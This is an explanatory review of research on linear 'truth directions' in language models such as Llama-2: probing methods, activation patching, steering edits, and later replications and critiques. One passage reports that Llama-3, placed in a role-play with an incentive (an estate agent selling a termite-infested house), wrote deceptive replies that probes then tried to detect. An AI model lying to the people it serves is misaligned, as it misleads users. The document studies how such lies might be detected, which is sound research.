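| Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) | 354 |
| Negated Spanish words | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (true) | 354 |
| Larger than | Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one. (false) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Fifty-eight is smaller than sixty-one. (true) | 1,980 |
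| City conjunctions | It is the case both that … and that … | 1,500 |
| City disjunctions | It is the case either that … or that … | 1,500 |

Several details of the construction remove shortcuts. The cities have more than 500,000 inhabitants and unique names. For the false statements, Marks and Tegmark drew each country as often as it occurs in the true ones. If they had drawn countries evenly from a list, "China" would have appeared far more often in true statements than in false ones, because China has many large cities. In the conjunctions, each half is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, independently of the other. Both halves are then true with probability $1/\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2} = 1/2$, so the dataset is balanced. In the disjunctions, each half is true with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, so that both halves are false half the time.

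The number comparisons use every ordered pair of the 45 numbers from 51 to 99 that don't end in zero (45 × 44 = 1,980). Each pair appears in both orders, so the words alone, without their order, don't indicate whether a statement is true. For example, the false statement "Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one" contains the same words as the true statement "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-eight."

Negation helps separate truth from probability. A model trained on ordinary text assigns a higher probability to "Paris is in France" than to "Paris is in Japan", so a probe could succeed by measuring probability instead of truth. Among the statements about cities, the two correlate at 0.85. For the negated statements the correlation is -0.63, because false statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France" still end in the expected word. A probe that measured probability would therefore misclassify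 most of the negated statements.

To test this directly, Marks and Tegmark added a dataset of 10,000 passages that make no factual claims. LLaMA-13B generated each passage, and the final token was either the most likely one or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on this "likely" dataset learns to recognise likely text without seeing any factual claims. For harder tests, they adapted three existing collections, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies and 31,960 factual claims from the CounterFact dataset.

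An early version of the paper reported results mainly for LLaMA-13B and repeated them for Llama-2 13B in an appendix. The version published in 2024 covers all three sizes of Llama-2, so much of the comparison between small and large models comes from that version.

### Plots of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark recorded the activation at the period that ends each statement, because their patching experiments suggested that the model gathers information about the sentence at that token. They then plotted each dataset along its first two principal components, computed without the truth labels. True and false statements formed separate clusters in most of the curated datasets.

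The separation appears in the early-middle layers and comes later for more complicated statements. In LLaMA-13B, conjunctions of city statements separate four layers later than single statements, which would make sense if the model first evaluates the parts and then combines them. On the interactive page that accompanies *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark point out that the "larger than" clouds also stretch along a second axis, which seems to represent the size of the difference between the two numbers. They were surprised that close comparisons are separated as well as obvious ones.

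Truth isn't the main source of variation in every dataset. The statements about companies use three templates, and their top two principal components mostly reflect which template a statement follows. The clean separation between true and false statements in some plots depends partly on the repetitive wording of the curated statements, though the messier datasets still show some separation when projected onto the principal components of the cities dataset.

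True and false statements don't separate along the same direction in every dataset. In Llama-2 13B, the true "larger than" statements lie on the opposite side from the true "smaller than" ones. In the 70B model, the two datasets separate along a common direction. For cities and negated cities, the directions in the 13B model are opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and eventually aligned.

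Marks and Tegmark consider three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features that correlate with truth in particular datasets. It might have several truth directions, such as one for plain statements and another for negated ones. Or it might represent truth along with other features whose correlation with truth varies between datasets. They favour the third explanation, which they call misalignment from correlational inconsistency.

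A short calculation shows how this could work. Let $t$ be the change in the activation when a statement becomes true, and let $f$ be the change when the city and the country belong together. In plain statements, truth and association coincide, so true and false statements differ by $t + f$. In negated statements a true sentence pairs a city with the wrong country, so the difference is $t - f$. The dot product of the two is

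$$(t + f)\cdot(t - f) = \|t\|^2 - \|f\|^2$$

If association is the larger feature, the result is negative and the two directions point away from each other. If the features are equally large, the directions are at right angles, and if truth is larger, they point the same way. The 13B model goes through these stages in order from early to late layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it first computes something like association and later a more abstract feature for truth.

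Training on both kinds of statement should cancel the association and leave truth, because the average of $t + f$ and $t - f$ is $t$. But the two directions would also be at right angles if the model had one truth feature for plain statements and an unrelated one for negated statements. A probe trained on both kinds could then succeed on both datasets by adding the two features together. The plots can't distinguish this explanation from the one that Marks and Tegmark prefer.

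### The mass-mean probe

Researchers usually fit linear classifiers with logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels. Those weights don't always point along the feature the researchers want to find. Suppose that truth has one direction and an unrelated feature, such as the length of a city's name, has another that isn't at right angles to it. Variation in length then blurs the difference between true and false, so logistic regression tilts its weights away from the length direction. This improves the classification, but the weights no longer point along truth.

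Marks and Tegmark propose a simpler alternative, the mass-mean probe. Its direction is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the data are centred on zero. Variation unrelated to truth averages out of $\theta$, so it doesn't tilt the direction.

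To classify new statements from the same dataset, the probe can also take account of that variation. Suppose that the true statements form a bell-shaped cloud around $\mu^+$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the false ones form a cloud of the same shape around $\mu^-$. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point $x$ measures how strongly $x$ favours "true":

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu^+)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu^+) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu^-)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu^-) = \theta^T\Sigma^{-1}x + c$$

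The quadratic terms $x^T\Sigma^{-1}x$ cancel because both groups have the same covariance $\Sigma$. The constant $c$ is zero when the data are centred and the two groups are equally large. The best classifier therefore uses the corrected direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, and Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives the same direction under these assumptions.

In two dimensions, let the average true statement be at (1, 0) and the average false one at (-1, 0), so that $\theta = (2, 0)$. Let the covariance matrix be

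$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both clouds are then stretched along the diagonal, as an unrelated feature at 45 degrees to truth would stretch them. The determinant is 0.36 - 0.25 = 0.11, and the corrected direction is

$$\Sigma^{-1}\theta = \frac{1}{0.11}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 10.9 \\ -9.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

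This is tilted by about 40 degrees from the mean difference. The tilt is useful as long as the unrelated feature behaves the same way in new data. Now suppose that a second dataset has the same means but is stretched along the other diagonal, so that the two entries of 0.5 become -0.5. With bell-shaped clouds, the error rates are as follows:

| Probe direction | Original data | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
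| Mean difference, (2, 0) | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Corrected, (10.9, -9.1) | 1.0% | 23% |

The correction reduces the errors by a factor of ten on the original data but more than doubles them on the second dataset. So Marks and Tegmark use the corrected version only when the test statements come from the training dataset, and the plain mean difference otherwise.

The mean difference has another useful property. If a researcher removes the component along $\theta$ from every activation, the true and false statements have the same average, and then no linear probe can do better than a constant guess on that dataset. No other single direction achieves this. (Marks and Tegmark take the result from a 2023 paper by Nora Belrose and colleagues on erasing concepts.)

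Features that vary independently of truth don't affect a mass-mean probe, but features that correlate with truth still do. In the calculation for city statements, the mean difference is $t + f$, which includes the full association between city and country. Only more varied data can remove the effect of these correlated features.

### From number comparisons to Spanish words

A probe that detects truth itself should also work on statements with a different topic and structure. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on each dataset using logistic regression, mass-mean probing and CCS, then tested them on all the others. In the most striking case, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations. This held for all three methods in both the 13B and 70B models.

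That result is hard to explain with simpler features. True and false comparisons contain the same words for numbers, so the probe can't have learned from them which words belong together. The early version of the paper also reports almost no correlation between truth and text probability for comparisons, so the probe had little opportunity to learn probability instead. The model must represent something that correct comparisons and correct translations share. Separate truth features for each type of statement would not explain this, but a shared truth feature would, as would a general feature for correctness or agreement.

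Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as the calculation with $t$ and $f$ predicts. For cities, most of the gain was on the negated Spanish statements, which might mean only that the probe had learned to handle the word "not". The gain from adding "smaller than" to "larger than" is better evidence, because neither dataset contains "not" or resembles the other tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that many published probes fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs. They call for the same remedy on a larger scale, with training data in which truth doesn't correlate with other concepts.

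Transfer also improved with model size. It was weakest at 7B, where mass-mean probes did worse than the other two kinds. At 13B and 70B, all three were about equally accurate. The early abstract presented mass-mean probes as generalising better than the alternatives, but the later results weaken that claim. The stronger evidence for mass-mean probes comes from experiments that steer the model's answers along each probe's direction.

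CCS worked much better here than in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, even though both studies paired simple statements with their opposites. The studies used different models, and Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers at the final word, while Marks and Tegmark probed at the period, in a middle layer for LLaMA-13B. No experiment has tested which of these differences matters. The earlier failure doesn't show that the information was missing, just as the failure of the first linear probes on Othello-GPT didn't.

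Probes trained on the "likely" dataset did poorly overall. They were accurate on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. The training text may explain part of the failure, since random web-like passages are very different from one-sentence facts. The negated statements provide a cleaner argument, because a probe that is accurate on both cities and negated cities can't be measuring probability. Probability correlates positively with truth in the first dataset and negatively in the second.

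The same design can't rule out that a probe tracks common belief instead of truth. Hardly anyone who knows the cities would dispute which countries they are in, so every curated statement, negated or not, gets the same label whether it is labeled by truth or by common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this, and also that their design can't separate "true" from "verifiable". Testing on popular misconceptions would separate truth from common belief, but only if the model has learned that they are misconceptions. If it has learned a misconception as fact, even a probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will label the misconception as true.

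## Turning false statements into true ones inside the model

To test whether Llama-2 uses the information their truth probes detect, Marks and Tegmark ran two experiments that changed the model's activations while it labelled a statement. They first replaced activations one at a time to see which ones affected the label, then moved those activations along the probes' directions.

### Replacing Chicago with Toronto

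The prompt lists three statements about cities. The first two have labels: Tokyo is in Japan (TRUE) and Hanoi is in Poland (FALSE). The third, that Chicago is in Canada, is followed by "This statement is:", so the model should predict FALSE. A second prompt is identical except that Toronto replaces Chicago, which makes the statement true.

Marks and Tegmark ran the model on the Toronto prompt and saved the residual stream at every token and layer. They then ran it on the Chicago prompt many times. In each run they overwrote a single activation with the saved one from the same token and layer, let the model finish its computation, and recorded

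$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$$

This technique is called activation patching. A large value means that replacing one activation was enough to push the model toward calling the false statement true.

In the 13B model, three groups of activations had a large effect. One is at the city's name and probably represents the city. Another, at the end of the prompt, already contains the answer. When Marks and Tegmark fed these activations directly to the model's output step, the top tokens were words like "true" and "TRUE". The third group, between these two, is at the last word of the statement and the period after it.

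"Canada" and the period are the same in both prompts, so their activations can differ only because attention has brought in information from the city's name. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that the middle group stores whether the statement is true. Patching can't confirm this, because it replaces the whole vector, including everything else that differs between a sentence about Toronto and one about Chicago. The vector might instead hold the city's actual country, which a later layer compares with "Canada", or only a feature for how closely the two names are associated.

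In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 238 pairs of city statements for the Llama model. The strongest effects were again over the city, the country and the end of the prompt. The pattern hardly changed when Meta trained the Llama model further to follow instructions (the correlation was at least 0.98 on all seven datasets). But Du and colleagues interpret the activations over the city and country as places where the model stores knowledge, so the pattern can be interpreted in more than one way.

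Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) cite this result in *Truth is Universal* as their reason for probing the last token of each statement, though they leave interventions to future work. The result doesn't hold everywhere, since in the 70B Llama-2 the middle group appears for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark used the translation statements to measure the effect of their probe directions.

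### Adding the probe's direction

For the second experiment, Marks and Tegmark edited only the middle group. They scaled each probe's direction $\theta$ so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same probe output as the average true statement:

$$p(\mu^- + \theta) = p(\mu^+)$$

A mass-mean direction already has the right length for the edit. The prompt contained two labelled Spanish translations, one true and one false, and then a new one to label. Marks and Tegmark added $\theta$ when the new statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true. None of the probes was trained on Spanish words, so a successful edit could not depend on a direction fitted to those statements.

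To measure the effect, let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, with a plus sign for true statements, a minus sign for false ones, and a star after the edit. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) for turning false into true is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

If the average difference is -0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, and the edit raises the average for false statements to +0.4, the NIE is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.75. An NIE of 0 means that the edit had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In this example, an NIE of 0.5 would bring the average to zero, where the model favours neither label on average. The formula for turning true statements into false ones is the same, with the plus and minus signs swapped.

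| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
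| | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The best result for the 13B model comes from the mass-mean probe trained on cities and their negations, with 0.85 and 0.97. Working independently, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) got 0.88 and 0.98 for the same probe in *MURANO*. It is therefore a solid finding that a vector computed from sentences about cities can make Llama-2 accept wrong Spanish translations and reject correct ones.

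The edit in the reproduction could be much larger than the distance between the average false statement and the average true one. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the vector $\theta$ at two tokens in every layer from 8 to 14. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total at each token could approach seven times $\theta$ by layer 14, unless the layers in between counteract it.

### Equal accuracy, unequal effects

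Logistic regression, mass-mean probing and CCS classify the Spanish statements about equally well. But when the probes are trained on cities and their negations in the 13B model, interventions along the logistic regression direction score only 0.33 and 0.52, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 for mass-mean. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the direction it finds.

The difference follows from what the two methods compute. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the mean difference was (2, 0) and the corrected direction was (10.9, -9.1). The corrected direction's second component helps a classifier by cancelling an unrelated feature, but using it to edit the model also changes that feature. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) states the general rule, which dates to a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues. Multiplying a linear probe's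 weights by the covariance matrix of the data gives the pattern that varies with the label. In the example, this turns (10.9, -9.1) back into (2, 0).

The scaling also puts logistic regression at a disadvantage. Under the formula above, the edit along (10.9, -9.1) becomes (1.18, -0.98). This shifts the probe's output by the full intended amount but covers only 59% of the distance along the truth axis. In general, if a probe's direction is at an angle $\varphi$ to the mean difference, its edit is shorter by a factor of $\cos\varphi$. The NIEs therefore reflect both whether the direction is right and whether the edit is long enough. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* instead compares directions using edits that change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

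The two methods sometimes find nearly the same direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine similarity between their directions for compassion is 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the model. For honesty, it is 0.94 in a Llama model but 0.80 in a Qwen model, where honest and dishonest text overlap more. The choice of probe also matters less in the 70B Llama-2, where all the truth probes score at least 0.89 for turning true statements into false ones. Logistic regression slightly beats mass-mean there when the probes are trained on statements about cities.

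A second mismatch between accuracy and effect appears in the number comparisons. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data improves accuracy on the Spanish statements but, in the 13B model, cuts the mass-mean NIEs from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it. It may happen because the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets separate in opposite directions in this model, so averaging them cancels much of the vector and weakens the edit. That would also explain why the drop disappears in the 70B model, where the two datasets share a direction.

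### Why "likely" text also works

The most awkward result, in the last row of the table, is that the mass-mean direction from "likely" text reaches 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, even though probes trained on this text classify true and false statements poorly. Marks and Tegmark describe the direction as a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth probes, but the table doesn't fully support this. In the 13B model, it scores higher than the mass-mean direction from "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in both columns. In the 70B model, it scores higher than three of the four mass-mean truth directions at turning false statements into true ones.

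They attribute this to the close correlation between truth and probability among the Spanish statements. A vector that makes "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'goat'" resemble likely text would then also make it resemble a true statement. This is plausible, but it weakens the whole experiment. If the test statements don't separate truth from probability, a high NIE can't show that the other directions represent truth either. The earlier transfer tests do separate the two, but only for classification.

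Steering the negated Spanish statements would help test this explanation, because truth and probability have a correlation of -0.89 in that dataset. Adding a truth direction to "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'meat'" should push the label toward TRUE. If the explanation is right, adding the "likely" direction to such statements should fail or push the label toward FALSE. Marks and Tegmark report no such test, and their discussion lists the success of the "likely" direction as an unanswered question.

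A crude disruption of the activations could also produce part of the effect. Suppose that an edit simply erases whatever distinguishes true statements from false ones, so that the model gives the same average answer $c$ whether the researchers add the vector or subtract it. With the values of -0.8 and +0.8 from before, the two NIEs are

$$\frac{c + 0.8}{1.6} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.8 - c}{1.6}$$

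With erasure alone, the NIEs for the two directions add up to 1 for any value of $c$, so an NIE of 0.5 each way can occur without a truth direction. The NIEs for cities and negations add up to 1.82 in the 13B model, which erasure can't explain. For "likely" the sum is 1.24 in the 13B model, so adding and subtracting the vector have different effects. In the 70B model the sum for "likely" is only 0.95, which disruption alone could explain.

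The "likely" probes are the only baseline in the table, though random vectors would also be a useful comparison. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three stricter controls for steering other behaviours: random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while all three controls had effects near zero. According to the paper, even a specific effect doesn't make a direction the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

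### Newer models, same kind of prompt

Du and colleagues also repeated the steering experiment with wider coverage than the original. They tested six datasets, including chemical symbols, inventors and scientific facts, and for each one computed the mass-mean direction from the other five. Effects ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 across Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and their further-trained versions. A direction computed from the original model steered its further-trained version about as well as that version's own direction did.

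These numbers are not NIEs, because Du and colleagues divide by the distance to complete certainty rather than the distance to a typical true statement. The worked example above would score (0.4 + 0.8) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67 by their method instead of 0.75. Their replication shows that the effect isn't limited to Llama-2 or to Spanish vocabulary. But all six test datasets consist of plain statements without "not", so they don't resolve the problem with "likely".

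In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to factual statements. They searched directly for vectors that make the model say "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true ones when removed, while changing its responses to unrelated instructions as little as possible. In the 7B Qwen model, removing one direction switched 100% of the answers, and so did removing mixtures of up to five perpendicular directions. In the 2B Gemma model, the rate fell from 100% with one direction to 27.1% with five.

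Yu and colleagues selected these vectors for their effect on the answer, so the vectors' ability to change it is weaker evidence that any of them encodes truth. But the results do weaken the case for a single truth direction. If five perpendicular directions can each control the answer, finding one that works doesn't mean that the model relies on it alone.

### Effects beyond the label

All of these steering experiments have the model judge a statement, and the original prompt demonstrates the task with two examples. An edit that changes the next word from FALSE to TRUE might therefore act on a feature the model computes only for such tasks, or on its preparation to give a particular answer. Marks and Tegmark computed their directions from statements without any labelling prompt, so the relevant feature exists without the task, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it in ordinary text.

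Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured an effect inside the model instead of in its choice of label. They gave Llama-2 and another open model, OLMo, a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" and a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". They moved the premise's activation along a truth direction and measured whether the hypothesis's activation also moved along it. They conclude that a premise affects the model's assessment of a hypothesis partly through such directions. This effect is closer to inference than choosing between two labels is, although their prompts still called each sentence "correct" or "incorrect".

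Tests on answers to questions give weaker results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) steered an 8B Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. A direction that classified truth across all their datasets lowered it by 0.07. The edits mostly changed the model's confidence and rarely changed its answer. They acted in only one layer, so a stronger edit might do more.

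Two other studies found no useful effect. In the small models tested in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a refusal direction controlled refusals, but pushing either way along a correctness direction had similar effects, with no sign that it added knowledge. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered the truth perfectly from a model, but small pushes along the fitted direction never made the model answer truthfully on questions it had been answering falsely.

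Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may combine several narrower truth directions into a general one, and that only the narrower ones affect what the model writes. If so, the general direction would be useful for detecting falsehoods but not for correcting them. For Llama-2, the evidence that truth directions control the output still comes almost entirely from prompts where the model has to judge whether a statement is true.

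## How far the truth direction reaches

A direction that controls Llama-2's verdicts on Spanish translations may still fail on other kinds of statement. Early in 2024, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) gave a new reason to expect such failures. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested in a comment thread about CCS that language models often encode combinations of features that seem to have no use. Marks describes trying to refute this with an experiment and confirming it instead.

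### A feature that reverses under "not"

XOR, short for "exclusive or", combines two yes-or-no features into one that is "yes" when exactly one of the two is "yes". The table shows the XOR of truth and negation for four statements.

| Statement | True? | Contains "not"? | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in the United States. | yes | no | yes |
| Chicago is in Madagascar. | no | no | no |
| Chicago is not in Madagascar. | yes | yes | no |
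| Chicago is not in the United States. | no | yes | yes |

The XOR of a statement's truth and the presence of "not" always matches the truth in statements without "not" and is always the opposite in statements with it. A probe trained only on plain statements can't distinguish truth from this XOR. If it learns the XOR, it will get every negated statement wrong.

This XOR is the association between city and country from the earlier calculation, which is useful for a model to compute. Marks therefore looked for an XOR that should be useless to any model. Marks added the prefix "Alice:" to half of the city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" to the other half. A linear probe at the final period, in layer 14 of Llama-2 13B, could predict almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present.

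This is surprising because a model that stores "Alice" along one direction and "not" along another does not automatically store their XOR. The four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram, and no straight line separates two opposite corners from the other two. A line can classify at most three corners correctly, or 75%. To do better, a probe needs a third direction. Marks also shuffled the network's weights and repeated the test. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled network, but the XOR probe did no better than 75%, so the third direction seems to come from training.

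Such features could make a probe fail even if its training data contain no misleading correlations. Suppose that the activations contain truth, coded as $\tau = \pm 1$, with strength $s$ along one direction. Along a perpendicular direction, they contain the XOR of truth and some unrelated feature, with strength $r$. If the unrelated feature never varies in the training data, the two signals always agree, and a mass-mean probe weights each by its strength. Up to a constant factor, its output is

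$$(s^2 + r^2)\,\tau \ \text{ on the training data}, \qquad (s^2 - r^2)\,\tau \ \text{ once the unrelated feature changes}$$

If the two signals are equally strong, the second output is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If the truth signal is twice as strong as the other, the output falls from 5 to 3, and the probe still classifies every statement correctly, but by a smaller margin.

Marks's own data look more like the second case. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but one trained on plain statements did much worse on negated ones. "Not" appeared along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from the sixth onward. Arbitrary XORs are apparently present but weak, while the XOR of truth and negation is stronger, presumably because the model needs it.

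In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Shah argued along these lines that training should give useful features more weight. He also pointed out that an XOR with "not" could be exactly what a model needs to process a negation. Another commenter, Hoagy, doubted that the model computes XORs at all. Two features may compete for the same attention heads, so that the model encodes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is also present. That would be enough for a probe, because with features $A$ and $B$ coded as 0 or 1,

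$$A \oplus B = A + B - 2AB$$

If a probe can read $A$, $B$ and a small shift that occurs only when both are present, it can add them up to get the XOR.

The effect may also be less general than the post's title suggests. One commenter tested a different model, using the sentiment of Amazon reviews instead of "not", and got no higher than 75%, a score that can be reached without a third direction. Another found that the smallest Pythia model exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one stage of training.

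### A plane instead of a line

Bürger and colleagues had a more direct way to deal with the reversing feature, which was to fit it together with truth. They approximate the activation for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and -1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for plain statements and -1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, whose sign reverses when a statement is negated, correspond to $t$ and $f$ in the earlier calculation for city statements. A probe trained only on plain statements therefore finds $t_G + t_P$. The product $\tau p$ is +1 exactly where the table above has "yes" in its last column, so $t_P$ is the direction of that XOR.

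Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions by least squares, using six topics and their negations, mainly in the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. Along $t_G$, the AUROC was 0.98 for plain and negated statements together. On topics left out of the fitting, the AUROC along $t_P$ was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

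Bürger and colleagues tested whether two directions are enough by averaging the true and the false activations separately in each dataset and computing the principal components of these averages. The first two components accounted for more than 60% of the variance and almost coincided with $t_G$ and $t_P$. Adding German translations or sentences with "and" or "or" produced no large third component. But when they removed the plane spanned by $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, true and false city statements still separated along another direction, which didn't transfer to other topics. They therefore claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

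They also built a classifier, TTPD, which learns $t_G$ first and then sets a threshold that depends on whether the statement is negated. The table compares its accuracy with that of the older methods.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on a new topic | 93.9% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 84.8% |
| Clear lies and clear honest replies | 93.8% | 79% | 90.5% | 73% |

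The second row comes from role-play, such as an estate agent who has to sell a house with termites. Llama-3 wrote 208 replies, and one of the researchers sorted them by hand. The accuracies cover the 104 unambiguous replies. TTPD scored 59% on 18 ambiguous lies. The prompt mentions the termites, so the classifier only has to detect that a reply conflicts with the prompt, rather than check it against stored knowledge. It might also detect the incentive to lie. TTPD recognised 82% of honest replies given despite an incentive, which is some evidence against this, but there were only six such replies.

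The same plane appeared in five other models, including the chat version of Llama-2 13B. This supports the word "universal" in the paper's title, at least for short factual sentences and models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Whether a probe finds the general direction also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain facts were nearly perfect on other plain facts from layer 4 onward. But their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they classified both kinds correctly only in the middle layers. A high score on statements like those it was trained on therefore doesn't show that a probe at that layer will generalise.

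Some transfer failures in Llama-2 may come from wording. Garg used the text-only test from the maps to study transfer between truth datasets. Classifiers trained on the wording of statements about cities and their negations scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish words. The mass-mean probes of Marks and Tegmark scored 96% there in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model, so wording can't account for their success. But when the wording classifier was trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, it got every one wrong, probably because a statement that begins with "ninety-eight" is usually true in one dataset and false in the other. The 13B probe scored 7% on the same test and the 70B probe 55%. The 13B probe may have learned which number comes first rather than whether the comparison is correct.

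### From one dataset to forty-one

All of these studies used short statements written for the purpose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, asked whether a linear probe can also recognise correct answers, summaries and story endings. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, with a correct and an incorrect version of each item. Where a dataset had no wrong answers, they mostly used GPT-4 to write convincing ones.

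A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 82% on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on the same eight, which belong to three types of task that were not in the training data. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Asking the model | Probability of the answer | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
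|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 64.8% | 60.9% | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 72.7% | 66.1% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1% | 64.3% | 72.2% | 77.1% |

Training a probe on more types of task generally raised its accuracy, but using more examples from each dataset made little difference, since ten worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if each dataset has its own misleading features, which cancel out when a probe has to work on many datasets at once.

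Liu and colleagues call the result a positive sign that a universal hyperplane exists. Scores of 70% to 77% are well above chance, but for Llama-2 13B the best probe beats asking the model directly by only 1.2 points. They selected the attention heads, from any layer, that best predicted correctness on the training tasks and joined their outputs into one vector, so the hyperplane does not correspond to a direction in the residual stream. Probes on the residual stream scored at least three points lower. They did not test whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's output.

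### Probes for a model's own mistakes

The most direct challenge comes from a team at Apple, in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). The team had models answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to mark the answers. Three of the datasets are general-knowledge quizzes, two contain arithmetic or word problems, one covers biology, and one tests reading comprehension. The team then trained logistic regression to predict the marks, mainly from Qwen 2.5 7B's last-layer activations at the token that ends the answer.

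Probes transferred well between the quizzes but poorly to biology and mathematics. The probes' cosine similarity was above 0.7 for the closest pair of quizzes and below 0.5 for most other pairs. Transfer was better for pairs with more similar directions (a correlation of 0.59). When Azizian and colleagues forced the probes to use few coordinates, most pairs shared less than 15% of their coordinates.

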